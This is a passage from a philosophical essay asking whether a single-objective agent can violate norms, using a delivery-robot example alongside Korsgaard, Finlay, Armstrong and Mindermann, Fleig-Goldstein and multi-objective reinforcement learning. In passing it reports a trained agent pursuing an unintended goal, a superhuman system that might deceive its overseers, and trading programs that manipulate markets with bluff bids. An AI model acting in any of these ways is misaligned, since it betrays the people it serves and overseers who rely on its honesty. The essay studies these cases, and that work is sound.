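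If Korsgaard is right, "take the most effective means" can't be the only principle that binds the robot, because another principle has to make parcels worth delivering. But that principle need not introduce a second value, since one requiring the robot to care only about parcels would seem to meet her condition. Her argument therefore counts against an agent with only one principle, but not obviously against an agent with only one objective.

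### Finlay's denial that there is such a norm

*Against all reason* (Finlay 2009) reverses Korsgaard's argument. If the rule about means needs support from further norms of reason, and there are no such norms, then the rule isn't a norm either.

He gives an independent argument for this conclusion, based on two tests. It must be possible to violate a genuine command of reason (the *possible violation* test, which he credits to Kant), and anyone who reasons must be able to see that the demand is legitimate (the *reasonable expectation* test). Finlay rewrites the rule until it passes the second test. "If you want something, take the means to it" would require superhuman feats, as well as actions that the agent has no idea would help. A man who plans to give his wife a sapphire ring, and discovers that he could get one only by stealing it, should drop the plan, so the rule has to permit that.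 Someone may value world peace and believe that only the slaughter of half the world's population would bring it about. She need not stop valuing peace, so the rule has to concern what people intend rather than what they desire. Finlay arrives at roughly this version:

If you intend an end and believe that an action is necessary for it, intend the action or stop intending the end.

This rule seems perfectly reasonable, but Finlay thinks nobody can violate it. Suppose you intend to spot a kitten on a dark floor so that you don't step on it, and you believe you have to turn on the light to see it. You intend to turn on the light, but not to startle the fish, even though you know the light will startle them. As long as you believe the light is necessary, your efforts to spot the kitten will be efforts to turn it on, and if you made no such efforts when the moment came, you would not be intending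 to spot the kitten at all. On this account, intending an end includes intending the means you believe necessary, so the rule is a truth of logic that nobody can break.

Some familiar cases look like violations. A smoker who has resolved to quit lights another cigarette. Finlay points out that one more cigarette is compatible with quitting tomorrow. If the smoker had resolved never to smoke again from that minute on, he abandons the resolution when he lights up. In an example of Korsgaard's, a woman is determined to ride a roller coaster but walks away in terror. Finlay thinks she is no longer determined to ride it. He cannot imagine someone giving in to temptation while still intending, at that moment, not to.

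These diagnoses are plausible, but each infers from what the person did that they no longer had the intention. Korsgaard warned against this inference because it leaves no rule to break. Finlay accepts that consequence, so pointing it out does not refute him. But he needs independent evidence that the smoker's intention has vanished, and what one philosopher can imagine is weak evidence. He is less confident about intentions that have merely slipped someone's mind, though he suspects that these are failures of memory and that the person doesn't really intend the end at such moments.

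Korsgaard argues that people must stick to their ends because someone who let every difficulty derail her would have no will of her own, only a succession of impulses, and so would not exist as an agent. Finlay replies that this would at most rule out always giving in, much as the advice to brush one's teeth allows for skipping an evening. People can also reject this kind of self, as many Buddhists and existentialists do. And if Korsgaard means that nobody can act without following the rule, the rule again fails the possible violation test.

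Finlay keeps the word "ought" for ordinary advice. If a dispatcher wants parcels delivered, "You ought to take route A" means that route A is the way to deliver them, and it can be true even if the dispatcher has never heard of route A. On this account, an "ought" is about how well an action serves some end. A shortfall is also a matter of how well an action serves an end, so an agent can fail to do what it ought in this sense without breaking any rule.

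The kitten argument covers only people who take *no* sufficient means to their end, which leaves a gap that matters for maximisers. In a note, Finlay allows that taking an inferior means for no good reason may also be irrational, and that this might give his opponents a way out, although he believes he could extend his case to cover it. Route B is still a means of delivering parcels, though an inferior one, so if the robot's end is to deliver parcels, the argument doesn't rule out a knowing choice of route B. If its end is to deliver as many parcels as possible, only route A is sufficient, and the argument applies in full. Whether the maximising rule passes Finlay's first test therefore depends on how we word the robot's end.

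### Walking and tripping

Korsgaard is a *constitutivist*, meaning that she derives the norms of action from what it is to be an agent. Lavin argues that constitutivists can't accept the imperatival reading of the error condition, though Korsgaard seems to. They hold that the capacity to act is in part the capacity to follow certain principles, so anyone who acts is committed to following them. But if a principle binds only agents who are able to violate it, the capacity to act is equally a capacity to violate it. The nature of agency then supports breaking the principle as much as following it, so it doesn't commit agents simply to following it. Lavin therefore keeps only the logical reading.

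Fix accepts the criticism but thinks it also applies to the logical reading, because both readings treat error as one more thing an agent can *do*. He imagines a person with one capacity for complying with principles and another for deviating from them. She would have to decide which to use, and any answer would be a further principle she could comply with or deviate from.

His solution is that error is an imperfect exercise of a capacity. Only a creature that can walk can trip, but tripping is walking that goes wrong, not a second skill. Similarly, a pupil who is adding 36 and 18 and writes down 2 has added badly, not exercised a special capacity for false sums. The capacity she is exercising determines what counts as success, so 2 would have been correct if she had been dividing. The possibility of failure comes with the capacity, but failure is not what the capacity is for. Fix quotes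 Kant, who called the possibility of deviating from reason's law an inability, and Gilbert Ryle, who called misspelling a liability rather than a competence.

The vinegar martini resulted from a false belief, but not every such error does. Fix borrows an example from J. L. Austin in which a soldier hears the order "right turn" and turns left, although he was paying attention and can tell right from left. The soldier has no false beliefs but still turns the wrong way, and a machine with worn gears might do the same.

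Lavin's second argument is about perfection. It seems possible for a person to develop her character so fully that she always acts correctly, and not by accident. If she can no longer err, the imperatival reading implies that no norm applies to her any more, which is hard to believe of someone so reasonable. Fix answers that even she can fail, because she is finite. For example, the most skilled builder of sandcastles may lose one to a wave from an undiscovered underwater volcano.

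It is doubtful whether this is the right kind of failure. As we saw, a day's bad luck adds nothing to the robot's shortfall. Likewise, the builder has failed if the principle is "build the castle", but not if it is "choose the best way to build it". Finlay similarly says that a man who trips because someone has tied his shoelaces together may be clumsy but isn't irrational. So Fix shows that a perfect agent can break principles about getting things done, but not that a perfect chooser can break a principle about choosing. The rule to maximise is naturally read as a principle about choosing.

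Fix also says that only organisms have capacities. Everything else has only what he calls *vulnerabilities*, such as the potential to explode, and a thing can't explode well or badly. Taken literally, this applies to the delivery robot too, so its nature would set no standard for what it does.

Constitutivists have a related problem explaining wickedness. If obeying the moral law is part of what makes something an action, then a person who breaks the law seems not to be acting at all. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, answers by distinguishing constitutive rules, which make an activity possible, from regulative rules, which guide people in carrying it out. An agent can then violate the moral law and still be an agent. The distinction is also useful for maximisers. A perfect maximiser cannot take the inferior route, because maximising perfectly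 is constitutive of being one. But a robot that takes route B by mistake may still be an agent with parcels as its objective, provided that something other than its behaviour makes them its objective.

### Any behaviour maximises something

There is a simple recipe for finding an objective that an agent maximises, whatever it does. Let π be the agent's policy, so that π(s) is the action it takes in state s. Now define a reward function that pays 1 for doing what the agent does anyway:

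R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

Over a day of 500 steps, the agent scores 500, and no policy could score more, so its shortfall is zero. The same result holds for a robot that delivers parcels, one that circles the depot and one that drives into the canal.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how serious the problem is for anyone who wants to learn what people value by watching them. They explain behaviour with a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can simply output the observed policy whatever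 the reward function is.

For example, suppose the robot takes route B every day. Here are some objectives one could attribute to it:

| Attributed objective | Best route | Shortfall of route B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point per parcel delivered | A | 2 |
| Minus 1 point per parcel delivered | C | 3 |
| 1 point per step along route B | B | 0 |

The robot is trying to deliver parcels on the first reading and to avoid delivering them on the second, and on both readings it isn't very good at what it is trying to do. More observation won't help decide between them, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible state.

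Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't help either. They measure a hypothesis's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any planner and reward function that fit the policy contain enough information to reproduce it, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy. But the reward of 1 for whatever the agent does, combined with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, needs only the policy and a few more lines of code. That makes it one of the simplest hypotheses, whereas a realistic account of a person's aims and biases takes much more code. Reversing the realistic account, so that the person wants the exact opposite and is systematically bad at getting it, also gives a hypothesis of about the same length.

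The measure of complexity depends on the programming language, and one could rig a language so that the realistic account was shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state these results only semi-formally, for "reasonable" languages. The practical danger does not depend on these details. They cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about a helper who doesn't know which reward function is the true one. Whatever policy the helper follows, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

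They conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* and can't derive them from behaviour. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because we often agree about who is being irrational.

Saying that an agent with one objective "maximises" is therefore empty until someone fixes the objective independently of what the agent does. The recipe above constructs the reward function from a finished policy, so nobody could have used that reward function to find the policy. A robot that compares three totals and picks the largest works differently from one that only stores the turns of route A, even though both take the same route.

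A machine's internal structure thus provides evidence that its behaviour doesn't. In a simple program, an engineer can find the numbers that the selecting step compares, which tells her what the planner is and rules out many of the rival reward functions. This is much harder for large neural networks. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, expects that reading beliefs and desires from the insides of AI systems will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. He cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that probes meant to detect a language model's beliefs fail on changes as slight as negating a sentence.

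Design documents and training records help too, but they mainly show what the company wanted. For example, training rewarded the mouse for reaching cheese, but it ran to the corner instead. Experiments may be more informative. If the robot takes route B only because route A is missing from its map, it should switch once a technician adds route A, whereas a robot whose objective is to drive route B should keep taking it.

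A sceptic could treat the corrected map as another state and extend the reward of 1 to whatever the robot does next. To resist this, we must assume that correcting the map changes what the robot can find, not what it pursues. That assumption is sensible, but it is the kind Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind.

### Committed to one goal and failing it

If evidence of this sort can determine an agent's objective, there is a fairly simple case that one goal is enough for normative failure. Limited agents fail at things they are committed to. People can be committed to combating climate change and admit that they do too little about it. Fleig-Goldstein adopts the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami's account, on which these people differ from those who don't care because they are prepared to criticise themselves, accept criticism from others and try to do better. Having a tendency, or a tendency to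 acquire one, is not enough for commitment, so someone who is liable to get hooked on social media has not committed himself to scrolling.

Fleig-Goldstein wants to know what it would take to hold an AI system responsible. He begins by separating commitment to a norm from compliance with it:

| | Complies with the norm | Violates the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Has a commitment to it | Moral agent, deserves praise | Accountable, and at first sight blameworthy |
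| Has no commitment to it | Merely conforms, deserves no praise | Incompetent, and not accountable |

An agent can violate a norm and still be committed to it. Perfect compliance is also not evidence of commitment, since a system may conform without being committed to anything.

Fleig-Goldstein tries to detect a system's commitments without direct access to its mind, by looking at how it copes when its limits change. A strategy is *resource-optimal* if no other strategy available under the system's constraints, such as its memory or speed, would serve the goal better in its environment. A rule of thumb for choosing chess moves may be excellent for a program that can look five moves ahead but poor for one that can look fifty ahead. *Meta-reflection* is the capacity to remain resource-optimal as the constraints change, by switching strategies when the old one is no longer the best available.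 He claims that meta-reflection towards a goal is necessary and sufficient for a commitment to it.

Suppose the delivery robot's memory has room for only two routes, B and C. Route B is then resource-optimal, despite its shortfall of 2. If a technician adds memory and loads route A, a robot with meta-reflection towards deliveries switches to A. If its battery later becomes too weak for any route but C, it takes C instead of stopping halfway along A.

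Commitments vary in strength. One vegan will eat meat to be polite, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. Fleig-Goldstein calls one commitment stronger than another only if everything that breaks the stronger one also breaks the weaker one, and some things break only the weaker one. This definition therefore doesn't rank someone who gives in when the restaurant has nothing else against someone who gives in only to avoid awkwardness.

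Fleig-Goldstein thinks language models can also have a limited commitment to norms of rationality. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, GPT-3 might apologise and agree, whereas its successor GPT-4 kept to 6. He contrasts this with image generators that drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised when the user complained, and drew another elephant.

Each of these tests involves a single goal and does not require the system to weigh a second value or respect a limit that comes before scoring. So if being committed to a goal and failing it is a normative failure, an agent with only one objective can fail normatively.

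### Whether commitment is more than shortfall

Resource-optimality is easy to express in terms of shortfall. For a set of constraints c, compare the policy followed with the best policy available under those constraints:

shortfall under c = J(best policy available under c) − J(policy followed under c)

A system has meta-reflection to the extent that this number stays at zero as c changes. The definition uses only scores, but it provides information that no single shortfall does. For example, two robots may both take route B today, one because it has no other good route in memory and the other because its steering is welded in place. Both have an ordinary shortfall of 2, but only the first will improve when it gets a better map.

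The goal, which the tester stipulates, partly determines whether the pattern is more than a series of shortfalls. Fleig-Goldstein stipulates it to avoid guessing what a system is really trying to do. If the goal is to obey the traffic laws, a failure is a violation, but only because traffic laws already sort acts into permitted and forbidden. If the goal is to deliver the most parcels, a failure on the same test is a shortfall. The test can establish that a robot reliably adjusts its behaviour to make more deliveries, but not that making only ten is forbidden.

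The account also comes close to explaining away every failure. Fleig-Goldstein notes that any system is resource-optimal relative to a large enough set of constraints. If the robot keeps taking route B even though route A is in its memory, we have to infer a further constraint, relative to which the robot is again doing its best. One could therefore eliminate failure by adjusting the constraints, just as the reward of 1 for whatever the agent does eliminated it by adjusting the objective. To prevent this, Fleig-Goldstein requires a constraint to be a material fact about the system that researchers can identify by intervening, for example by adding memory and measuring what changes.

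Fleig-Goldstein applies the same method to two people who both eat meat on the desert island. The first thinks eating meat is wrong but lacks the willpower to starve. The second believes veganism has an exception for survival. A drug that boosted willpower might keep the first from eating meat but would make no difference to the second, so only the first has failed by her own standard. This is a good way to distinguish a weak commitment from a commitment to something else. But he also suggests showing the first person vegan documentaries, which might change what she values and not just her motivation to live up to it, so the method needs the assumption about stable objectives here too.

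The most common objection will probably be that the account is too broad. A smart toaster that fetched bread from the bread box, and ordered more online when the box was empty, would count as committed to toasting. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this, and says he would accept the same of a stream that finds its way around an obstacle. Such commitments are weak and don't make anything a responsible agent. But a stream stopped by a dam hasn't violated anything, so commitment in this sense can't be sufficient for violation.

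On Fleig-Goldstein's account, whether a committed system is answerable for a failure depends on the kind of constraint that caused it. Suppose a driver misses a speed-limit sign. If she missed it because another car was overtaking her dangerously, the constraint is *excusable*, and she did something wrong but isn't to blame. If she missed it because she was upset about work, the constraint is *forgivable*, and she deserves a ticket. If she repeatedly drives drunk, the constraint undermines her competence, and she should lose her licence. Fleig-Goldstein thinks the classification depends mainly on whether the agent can reasonably be expected to improve. He leaves open whether it rests on moral facts or on social convention, but it doesn't follow from the scores in either case.

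His scheme has no place for a fully competent agent that persistently refuses to do better, because he interprets a persistent failure to adjust as a lack of capacity. Korsgaard would probably object that true practical irrationality has again been explained away, this time by the agent's limitations instead of its false beliefs. Fix would be less troubled, since he already regards error as a defect in the exercise of a capacity.

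One could add a principle such as "do the best you can with what you have". A robot that kept to route B after getting the memory and the map for route A might then violate that principle, even with no objective besides parcels. Such a robot usually corrects its course, which would be a reason to think the principle fits it better than it fits a stream. Someone could still reply that the robot did the best it could with its faulty route selector, and the totals of 12 and 10 can't be used to decide whether that fault is an excuse.

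## What further objectives add: limits, priorities and options that cannot be ranked

So far the robot's objective has counted only parcels, and parcel totals have turned out to be a poor guide to violations. One explanation is that the totals leave something out. Crossing a closed footpath differs in kind from failing to deliver a parcel, and delivering extra parcels doesn't undo it. On this view, an agent breaks a norm only when it fails in one respect and success in another does not make up for it. Its options must then be scored separately on at least two objectives, called *value dimensions*.

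The robot's second dimension is crossings. If each crossing counts as −1, so that higher is better in both dimensions, route A scores (12, −1), route B (10, 0) and route C (7, 0). Such a list of scores is called a vector. The three vectors alone don't determine which route to take, and the methods for choosing between them can go wrong in different ways.

### Adding up the scores

The simplest method gives each dimension a weight and adds up the results:

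score(x) = w₁V₁(x) + w₂V₂(x) + … + wₙVₙ(x)

Here V₁(x) is option x's score in the first dimension, and w₁ is the weight of that dimension. The earlier penalty of three points per crossing is such a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 for parcels and 3 for crossings. It puts route B first with 10 points, as the council would like. But route A has a shortfall of 1 and route C a shortfall of 3, so route A counts as the smaller failure even though it crosses the closed path. A second dimension is therefore not sufficient for violation, because the sum turns the two scores into one, which again ranks options only as better or worse.

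A reader made this point in the discussion of an essay by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, who favour giving AI systems several objectives. The reader asked whether, if a function S turns the vector V into one number, the agent isn't just maximising a single, more complicated objective, S(V).

The question also applies when scores are transformed before they are added. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) does this so that losses weigh more than gains. One of its functions turns a positive score x into ln(x + 1) and a negative one into 1 − exp(−x). Applied to the day's totals, it gives route A about 0.85, route B 2.40 and route C 2.08, so the crossing drops route A to last place. Enough parcels can still outweigh a crossing, but a route with one crossing would need 61 parcels to beat route B, and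 a route with two would need more than 6,500.

Weighted sums can also miss options that somebody might reasonably want. Suppose a route D makes 16 deliveries with two crossings. If w is the weight of a crossing, route A beats route B only if w is less than 2, and beats route D only if w is more than 4, so no weight makes route A the best of the three. Yet route A delivers more than route B and crosses less than route D, and a company whose permit covered one crossing a day would want it. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, count this among the main limitations of a single reward. The missed options lie where the curve of best available trade-offs bends inwards.

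Adding scores also makes it harder to tell which part of the total represents the rule. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an experiment by Noothigattu and colleagues with the video game Pac-Man, where not eating ghosts stood in for ethical behaviour. The researchers trained one policy to maximise points and another from demonstrations of the desired behaviour, and a third program chose between the two at each moment. The rewards behind the supposedly ethical policy mixed points for ordinary play with penalties for eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik object that nothing in this set-up represents morality alone, so there is no principled basis for calling Pac-Man's behaviour moral or immoral.

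### Limits

A *constraint* keeps the crossings out of the score. It sets a limit d on them, and the robot maximises deliveries within that limit:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

J(π) is still the expected number of deliveries, and C(π) is the expected number of crossings, which engineers call the cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven versions of this idea. In each, the policies that meet the limit are called *feasible*, and the optimal policy is the feasible one with the highest reward.

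With d = 0, the formula gives the same results as the footpath rule. Route A violates the constraint even though it has no shortfall in deliveries, while route C satisfies the constraint but delivers too few parcels. The constraint therefore introduces a kind of failure that more deliveries cannot fix, since route A would still be outside the feasible set if it delivered a thousand parcels.

A limit differs slightly from a second value because it requires only that there not be too many crossings. With d = 1, routes A and B both comply, so the limit gives no reason to prefer B, even though B avoids a crossing. Someone who valued a quiet footpath would always prefer fewer crossings.

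It also matters what the limit applies to. Suppose d = 0.5, and the robot tosses a coin each morning, taking route A on heads and route B on tails:

- expected deliveries: 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 10 = 11
- expected crossings: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

This policy complies with the limit, and no other mixture of the three routes that complies does better. Over 200 working days, the robot will use the closed path on about 100. It still complies on those days, because the limit applies to the policy's average. But if the council's rule is a duty to keep off the path on every trip, the robot violates it whenever the coin lands on heads.

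Engineers can also write down the stricter rule. Wachi and colleagues distinguish limits on expected cost, which concern "averaged" safety, from limits that must hold with probability 1. If the robot must be certain to make no more than 0.5 crossings a day, it can't make any, so it can complete only ten deliveries. Stricter limits usually reduce the reward, as this one does. The two kinds of limit are equivalent when d = 0, because the number of crossings is never negative and can average zero only if the robot practically never crosses. *FISAR* (2020) uses the same fact to convert a limit on every step into a limit on a total, by counting each bad step as 1 and requiring the total not to exceed zero.

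A limit on the chance that anything goes wrong at all falls between a limit on the average and a requirement of certainty. The chance of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the average number of unsafe steps, so keeping the average below 0.01 also keeps the chance below 1 per cent. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost function built on this idea, but notes that the two limits are not equivalent. For example, a robot might stray onto the path one day in 200 and spend three steps there each time. Its 0.5 per cent daily chance of straying is within the limit, but its average of 0.015 unsafe steps a day is not. Whether a policy breaks the rule "hardly ever use the path" can therefore depend on which limit is used to express the rule.

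A limit on a daily total can also make an act wrong because of what came before it. If the council permits two crossings a day, the third is forbidden even if it is exactly like the first. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn such a limit into a rule for each step by having the agent track how much of its budget is left.

They also raise the question of when an agent has to be safe. Some training methods are designed to keep it within the limit throughout training, but methods for limits on a total are usually meant to produce compliance only by the end. A robot trained in the second way might cross the path dozens of times before it learned a policy that never does. Its final policy would satisfy C(π) ≤ 0, but that wouldn't settle whether the earlier crossings were violations, which would depend on the council's rule.

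Sometimes no option complies. If roadworks divert routes B and C across the footpath too, the feasible set is empty and the formula does not select any policy. The robot could perhaps avoid crossings by staying at the depot, but if the company has also promised nine customers their parcels, that would break the promise. According to Smith and colleagues, this is the general situation when fundamental values conflict, since any solution will violate at least one of them.

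### Priorities

Unlike a constraint, *lexical priority* can still produce a choice when every route crosses the path. It ranks the values themselves. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and look at the second letter only to break ties. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the rule for policies is:

- Π₁ = the policies with the highest J₁
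- Π₂ = the policies in Π₁ with the highest J₂, and so on

The paper's example is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two duties. For the delivery robot, avoiding crossings comes before delivering parcels. Routes B and C tie on crossings, so the robot takes route B, which delivers more parcels. If roadworks leave only routes with crossings, it takes the one with the fewest.

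The full ranking is B, C, A. No number of extra parcels would move route A ahead of route C, or even ahead of a route that delivered nothing but stayed off the path. The new kind of failure is giving up something of higher rank for any amount of something of lower rank. A single number describes such failures poorly, so *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019), which studies repeated choices between options with unknown pay-offs, introduces a "lexicographic regret" with several dimensions. Similarly, we could describe route A as one crossing worse than route B but two parcels better, and route C as equal to route B on crossings but three parcels worse.

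Still, a priority only ranks the routes. Route A comes last, but some route always does, and when every route crosses, so does the best one. To prohibit a route, we would have to add that the robot may never give up a higher value for a lower one. Many people would accept this principle, but it isn't part of the ordering.

Strict priority also has absurd results when only a small amount of the higher value is at stake. Suppose gusts of wind push the robot onto the path one day in 10,000 on route B and one day in 20,000 on route C. The priority rule then selects route C, which delivers three fewer parcels a day and prevents, on average, one crossing every 20,000 days. Each prevented crossing therefore means 60,000 fewer parcels delivered.

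The usual remedy is a threshold. The robot treats all policies with fewer than, say, 0.001 expected crossings as equally good in that respect, and then compares them by deliveries. This solves the problem with the wind but makes learning harder. Standard methods work backwards from the end of the task using the *Bellman equation*, which relates the value of a state to the value of the states that can follow it. They work only if the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. With a threshold on the day's total, the best way to continue may depend on how much of the allowance the agent has already used.

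In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) report that the few earlier methods for lexical tasks, in which objectives have a strict order of priority, were rules of thumb without theoretical guarantees, and that some could fail to reach the goal. They propose fixes and a new algorithm that may do better. Designers who give a robot an order of priorities therefore can't assume that the trained robot will follow it.

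A formula meant to express priorities can also reverse them. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a method for training a language model to produce scientific ideas, using a checklist of nine yes-or-no items. Five are primary, such as whether the idea is feasible, and four are secondary. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets. The second rule is meant to encourage progress early in training. But an idea that meets all five primary items gets a reward of 5, while one that meets only three primary items and all four secondary ones gets 7. A strict hierarchy would rank the first idea higher.

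Knoks and Slavkovik object to fixed priorities even when they work exactly as intended. They discuss a system by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that has a separate reward function for each ethical value and a fixed order among them. They like the separate functions, because a single reward allows an act to be good in only one respect. Smoking a cigarette, for example, is good for the pleasure it gives and bad for the smoker's health. But they reject the fixed order. If you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and see a child drowning on the way, the child's welfare matters more than the promise, but most philosophers think that in other situations a promise can matter more than someone's welfare.

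If the child on the way is only bored and wants company, you should keep your promise, even though the child's welfare is at stake in both cases. A defender of priorities could divide welfare into saving lives, which ranks above promises, and relieving boredom, which ranks below them. But then she also has to place broken arms, lost toys and mild fevers, and each of these may compare differently with a promise to attend a dinner than with a promise to attend a wedding. She would end up weighing the cases one by one and recording the results as a ranking. The objection is less serious for a robot with a narrow job, because its designers can foresee most of the conflicts.

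Knoks and Slavkovik's second complaint about the system concerns "achievement", a supposedly ethical value that represents the agent's own objective. If achievement ranks last, the agent picks the one of the morally best policies that best serves its own objective. But Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues only require that it not rank first. If it ranks above some of the ethical values, the agent will sometimes sacrifice those values to its own success while correctly following its priorities.

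### A minimum for each value

In Simon (1955), *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon proposes a rule that doesn't maximise anything. It sets a minimum kᵢ for each value:

x is satisfactory ⇔ Vᵢ(x) ≥ kᵢ for every i

Suppose the robot must deliver at least nine parcels and may not cross the path. Route B meets both requirements, route A crosses the path, and route C delivers too few parcels. Doing better on one requirement can't make up for failing the other, so the company's minimum and the council's rule are equally binding. Under the constraint alone, no number of deliveries was too low.

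Simon wanted to describe how people with limited knowledge make decisions, and his rule suits them because it needs no exchange rates between objectives. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, without knowing how much salary a better climate is worth. She can still look for a job that is acceptable in all four respects. The same rule works for a group whose members want different things, and for a single option with several possible outcomes.

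The rule does not guarantee that any option is satisfactory. If the company raises its minimum to 11 parcels, all three routes fail. Simon describes two responses to this problem. People may lower their standards, which tend to fall when satisfactory options are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find. Or they may look for options they had not considered, as more persistent people do. Lowering the standard makes sense for deliveries if 11 was only what the company hoped for. It makes much less sense for the footpath, because the council's rule would do little to limit the company if it lapsed whenever it was hard to follow.

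Smith and colleagues point out that if a cautious system has dozens of objectives, almost any action will be bad for one of them, so the system will usually do nothing. They add that this might be useful, because it could show when to ask a human for a decision. That is reasonable if waiting is harmless, but not if, for example, a robot has stopped on a level crossing.

Like satisficing on a single scale, the rule permits the robot to dump a parcel it could have delivered. A constraint avoids this defect because the robot must still deliver as many parcels as it can within the limit.

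### Options that cannot be ranked

If nobody knows how many parcels a crossing is worth, and nobody has set a limit or a priority, the robot can still compare routes when one is at least as good as another in every respect:

x dominates y ⇔ Vᵢ(x) ≥ Vᵢ(y) for every i, and Vᵢ(x) > Vᵢ(y) for at least one i

This gives a *partial order*, in which only some pairs of options are ranked. Route B dominates route C, because it delivers more and crosses no more often. Route A is not ranked against B or C, because it is better than each in one respect and worse in the other.

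Taking route C is a failure here, and would still be one under any positive weights for parcels and crossings. But it resembles a shortfall more than a violation, since its only fault is that a better route was available. Taking route A is not a failure at all. By adding crossings as a second dimension and refusing to weigh them against parcels, we have made the route across the closed footpath acceptable, which the council would presumably dislike.

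With a partial order, a series of acceptable choices can also end badly. Suppose the robot plans to take route B, then switches to route A, which is not worse overall. Later it switches from A to route C, which is not worse overall than A. It ends up on a route that is worse than its original choice, B, in one respect and better in none. Each switch is acceptable if the robot compares the new route only with the one it replaces, so to avoid the bad result it has to remember which options it has already given up.

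The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that when neither of two options is better, they often can't be equally good either. Someone might be torn between route A, which has 12 parcels and a crossing, and route B, which has 10 parcels and no crossing. If the routes were equally good, adding one parcel to route A would make it better than route B. But the person will probably be just as torn with 13 parcels on route A, so the routes were not equally good.

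Many philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks they are *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems to have been more creative than the other. Mozart was clearly more creative than some very bad painter. A series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, could lead from the bad one up to Michelangelo. It is hard to believe that one small improvement could separate a painter who is comparable with Mozart from one who is not. If it cannot, Michelangelo is also comparable with Mozart, though neither better, worse nor equal.

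This argument is open to doubt, because many small steps can cross a boundary that no one can locate, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. John Broome has suggested that in hard cases it is vague which option is better. The dispute matters less to the question of failure than it may seem, because on each of these accounts someone who chooses either of two such options has not chosen the worse one, and so there is no shortfall.

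Chang does see a difference in how the person should go on. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she argues that when options are on a par, we can create new reasons for one of them by committing ourselves to it. A woman who has committed herself to a career in music may then have most reason to practise, although a career in law was on a par with it. If she drifts into law without reconsidering, we could perhaps criticise her for failing her commitment. That criticism would depend on the commitment, since the two careers themselves are still on a par.

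### The case for vector rewards

Vamplew and colleagues think that designers should keep the scores separate in any case. They were responding to a paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, which argued that maximising a single reward is enough to produce every ability we associate with intelligence. Silver and his co-authors regard having several objectives as a special case. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry.

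Part of their case is mathematical. Besides the options that weighted sums miss, they mention that some preferences, such as lexical ones, cannot be represented by a single number. This is true in general, but not for short lists of options. With a weight of 6 per crossing, routes A, B and C score 6, 10 and 7, which reproduces the lexical ranking. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove more generally that ordinary reward functions cannot express most tasks with several objectives.

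They also appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but animals pursue food, water, company and relief from pain as separate goals. Some brain regions may value these goals on a common scale, but the weights change, so that food counts for more when an animal is hungry. This is good evidence against fixed weights but weaker evidence against a single score, because the score could take the animal's hunger into account.

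The practical benefits are easier to accept. An agent that has learned about deliveries and crossings separately can adapt quickly if the company changes how much each one matters, whereas an agent that has only observed the total has to learn again. Separate scores also help explain why the robot crossed the path after an accident. A single score can show only that crossing maximised the reward, while two scores can show that the robot gained two parcels for one crossing, and what it would have done had crossings counted for more. Vamplew and colleagues propose a regular cycle in which the agent computes a set of policies for different trade-offs, selects one, carries it out, and has a human or another system review the outcome.

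They also want an agent to recognise when it doesn't know which trade-off people want. If a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, a system that has never had to weigh animals against products should ask a responsible person, or shut down safely if it has time. They concede that a superhumanly intelligent system might deceive its overseers, and claim only that several objectives would make it more transparent than a single objective would.

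These are good reasons for designing agents with vector rewards, but not for thinking that only such agents can violate norms. In one of Vamplew and colleagues' own examples, programs trade locally generated electricity on behalf of homeowners. Each program's goal is to keep the household comfortable and its costs low, and manipulating the market with bluff bids might be the best way to achieve this. The researchers call this behaviour unacceptable even if it is optimal for the reward. So a program with a single reward can apparently do something it ought not to do, at least by an outside standard.

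### Whether violation needs a second value

The five methods treat the routes as follows:

| Method | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 3 points per crossing | 9 points | 10 points, best | 7 points |
| Constraint, no crossings | Violation | Best permitted | Permitted, 3 parcels short |
| Lexical priority, crossings first | Third | First | Second |
| Minimum levels, 9 parcels and no crossings | Fails on crossings | Passes | Fails on deliveries |
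| Partial order | Not dominated | Not dominated | Dominated by B |

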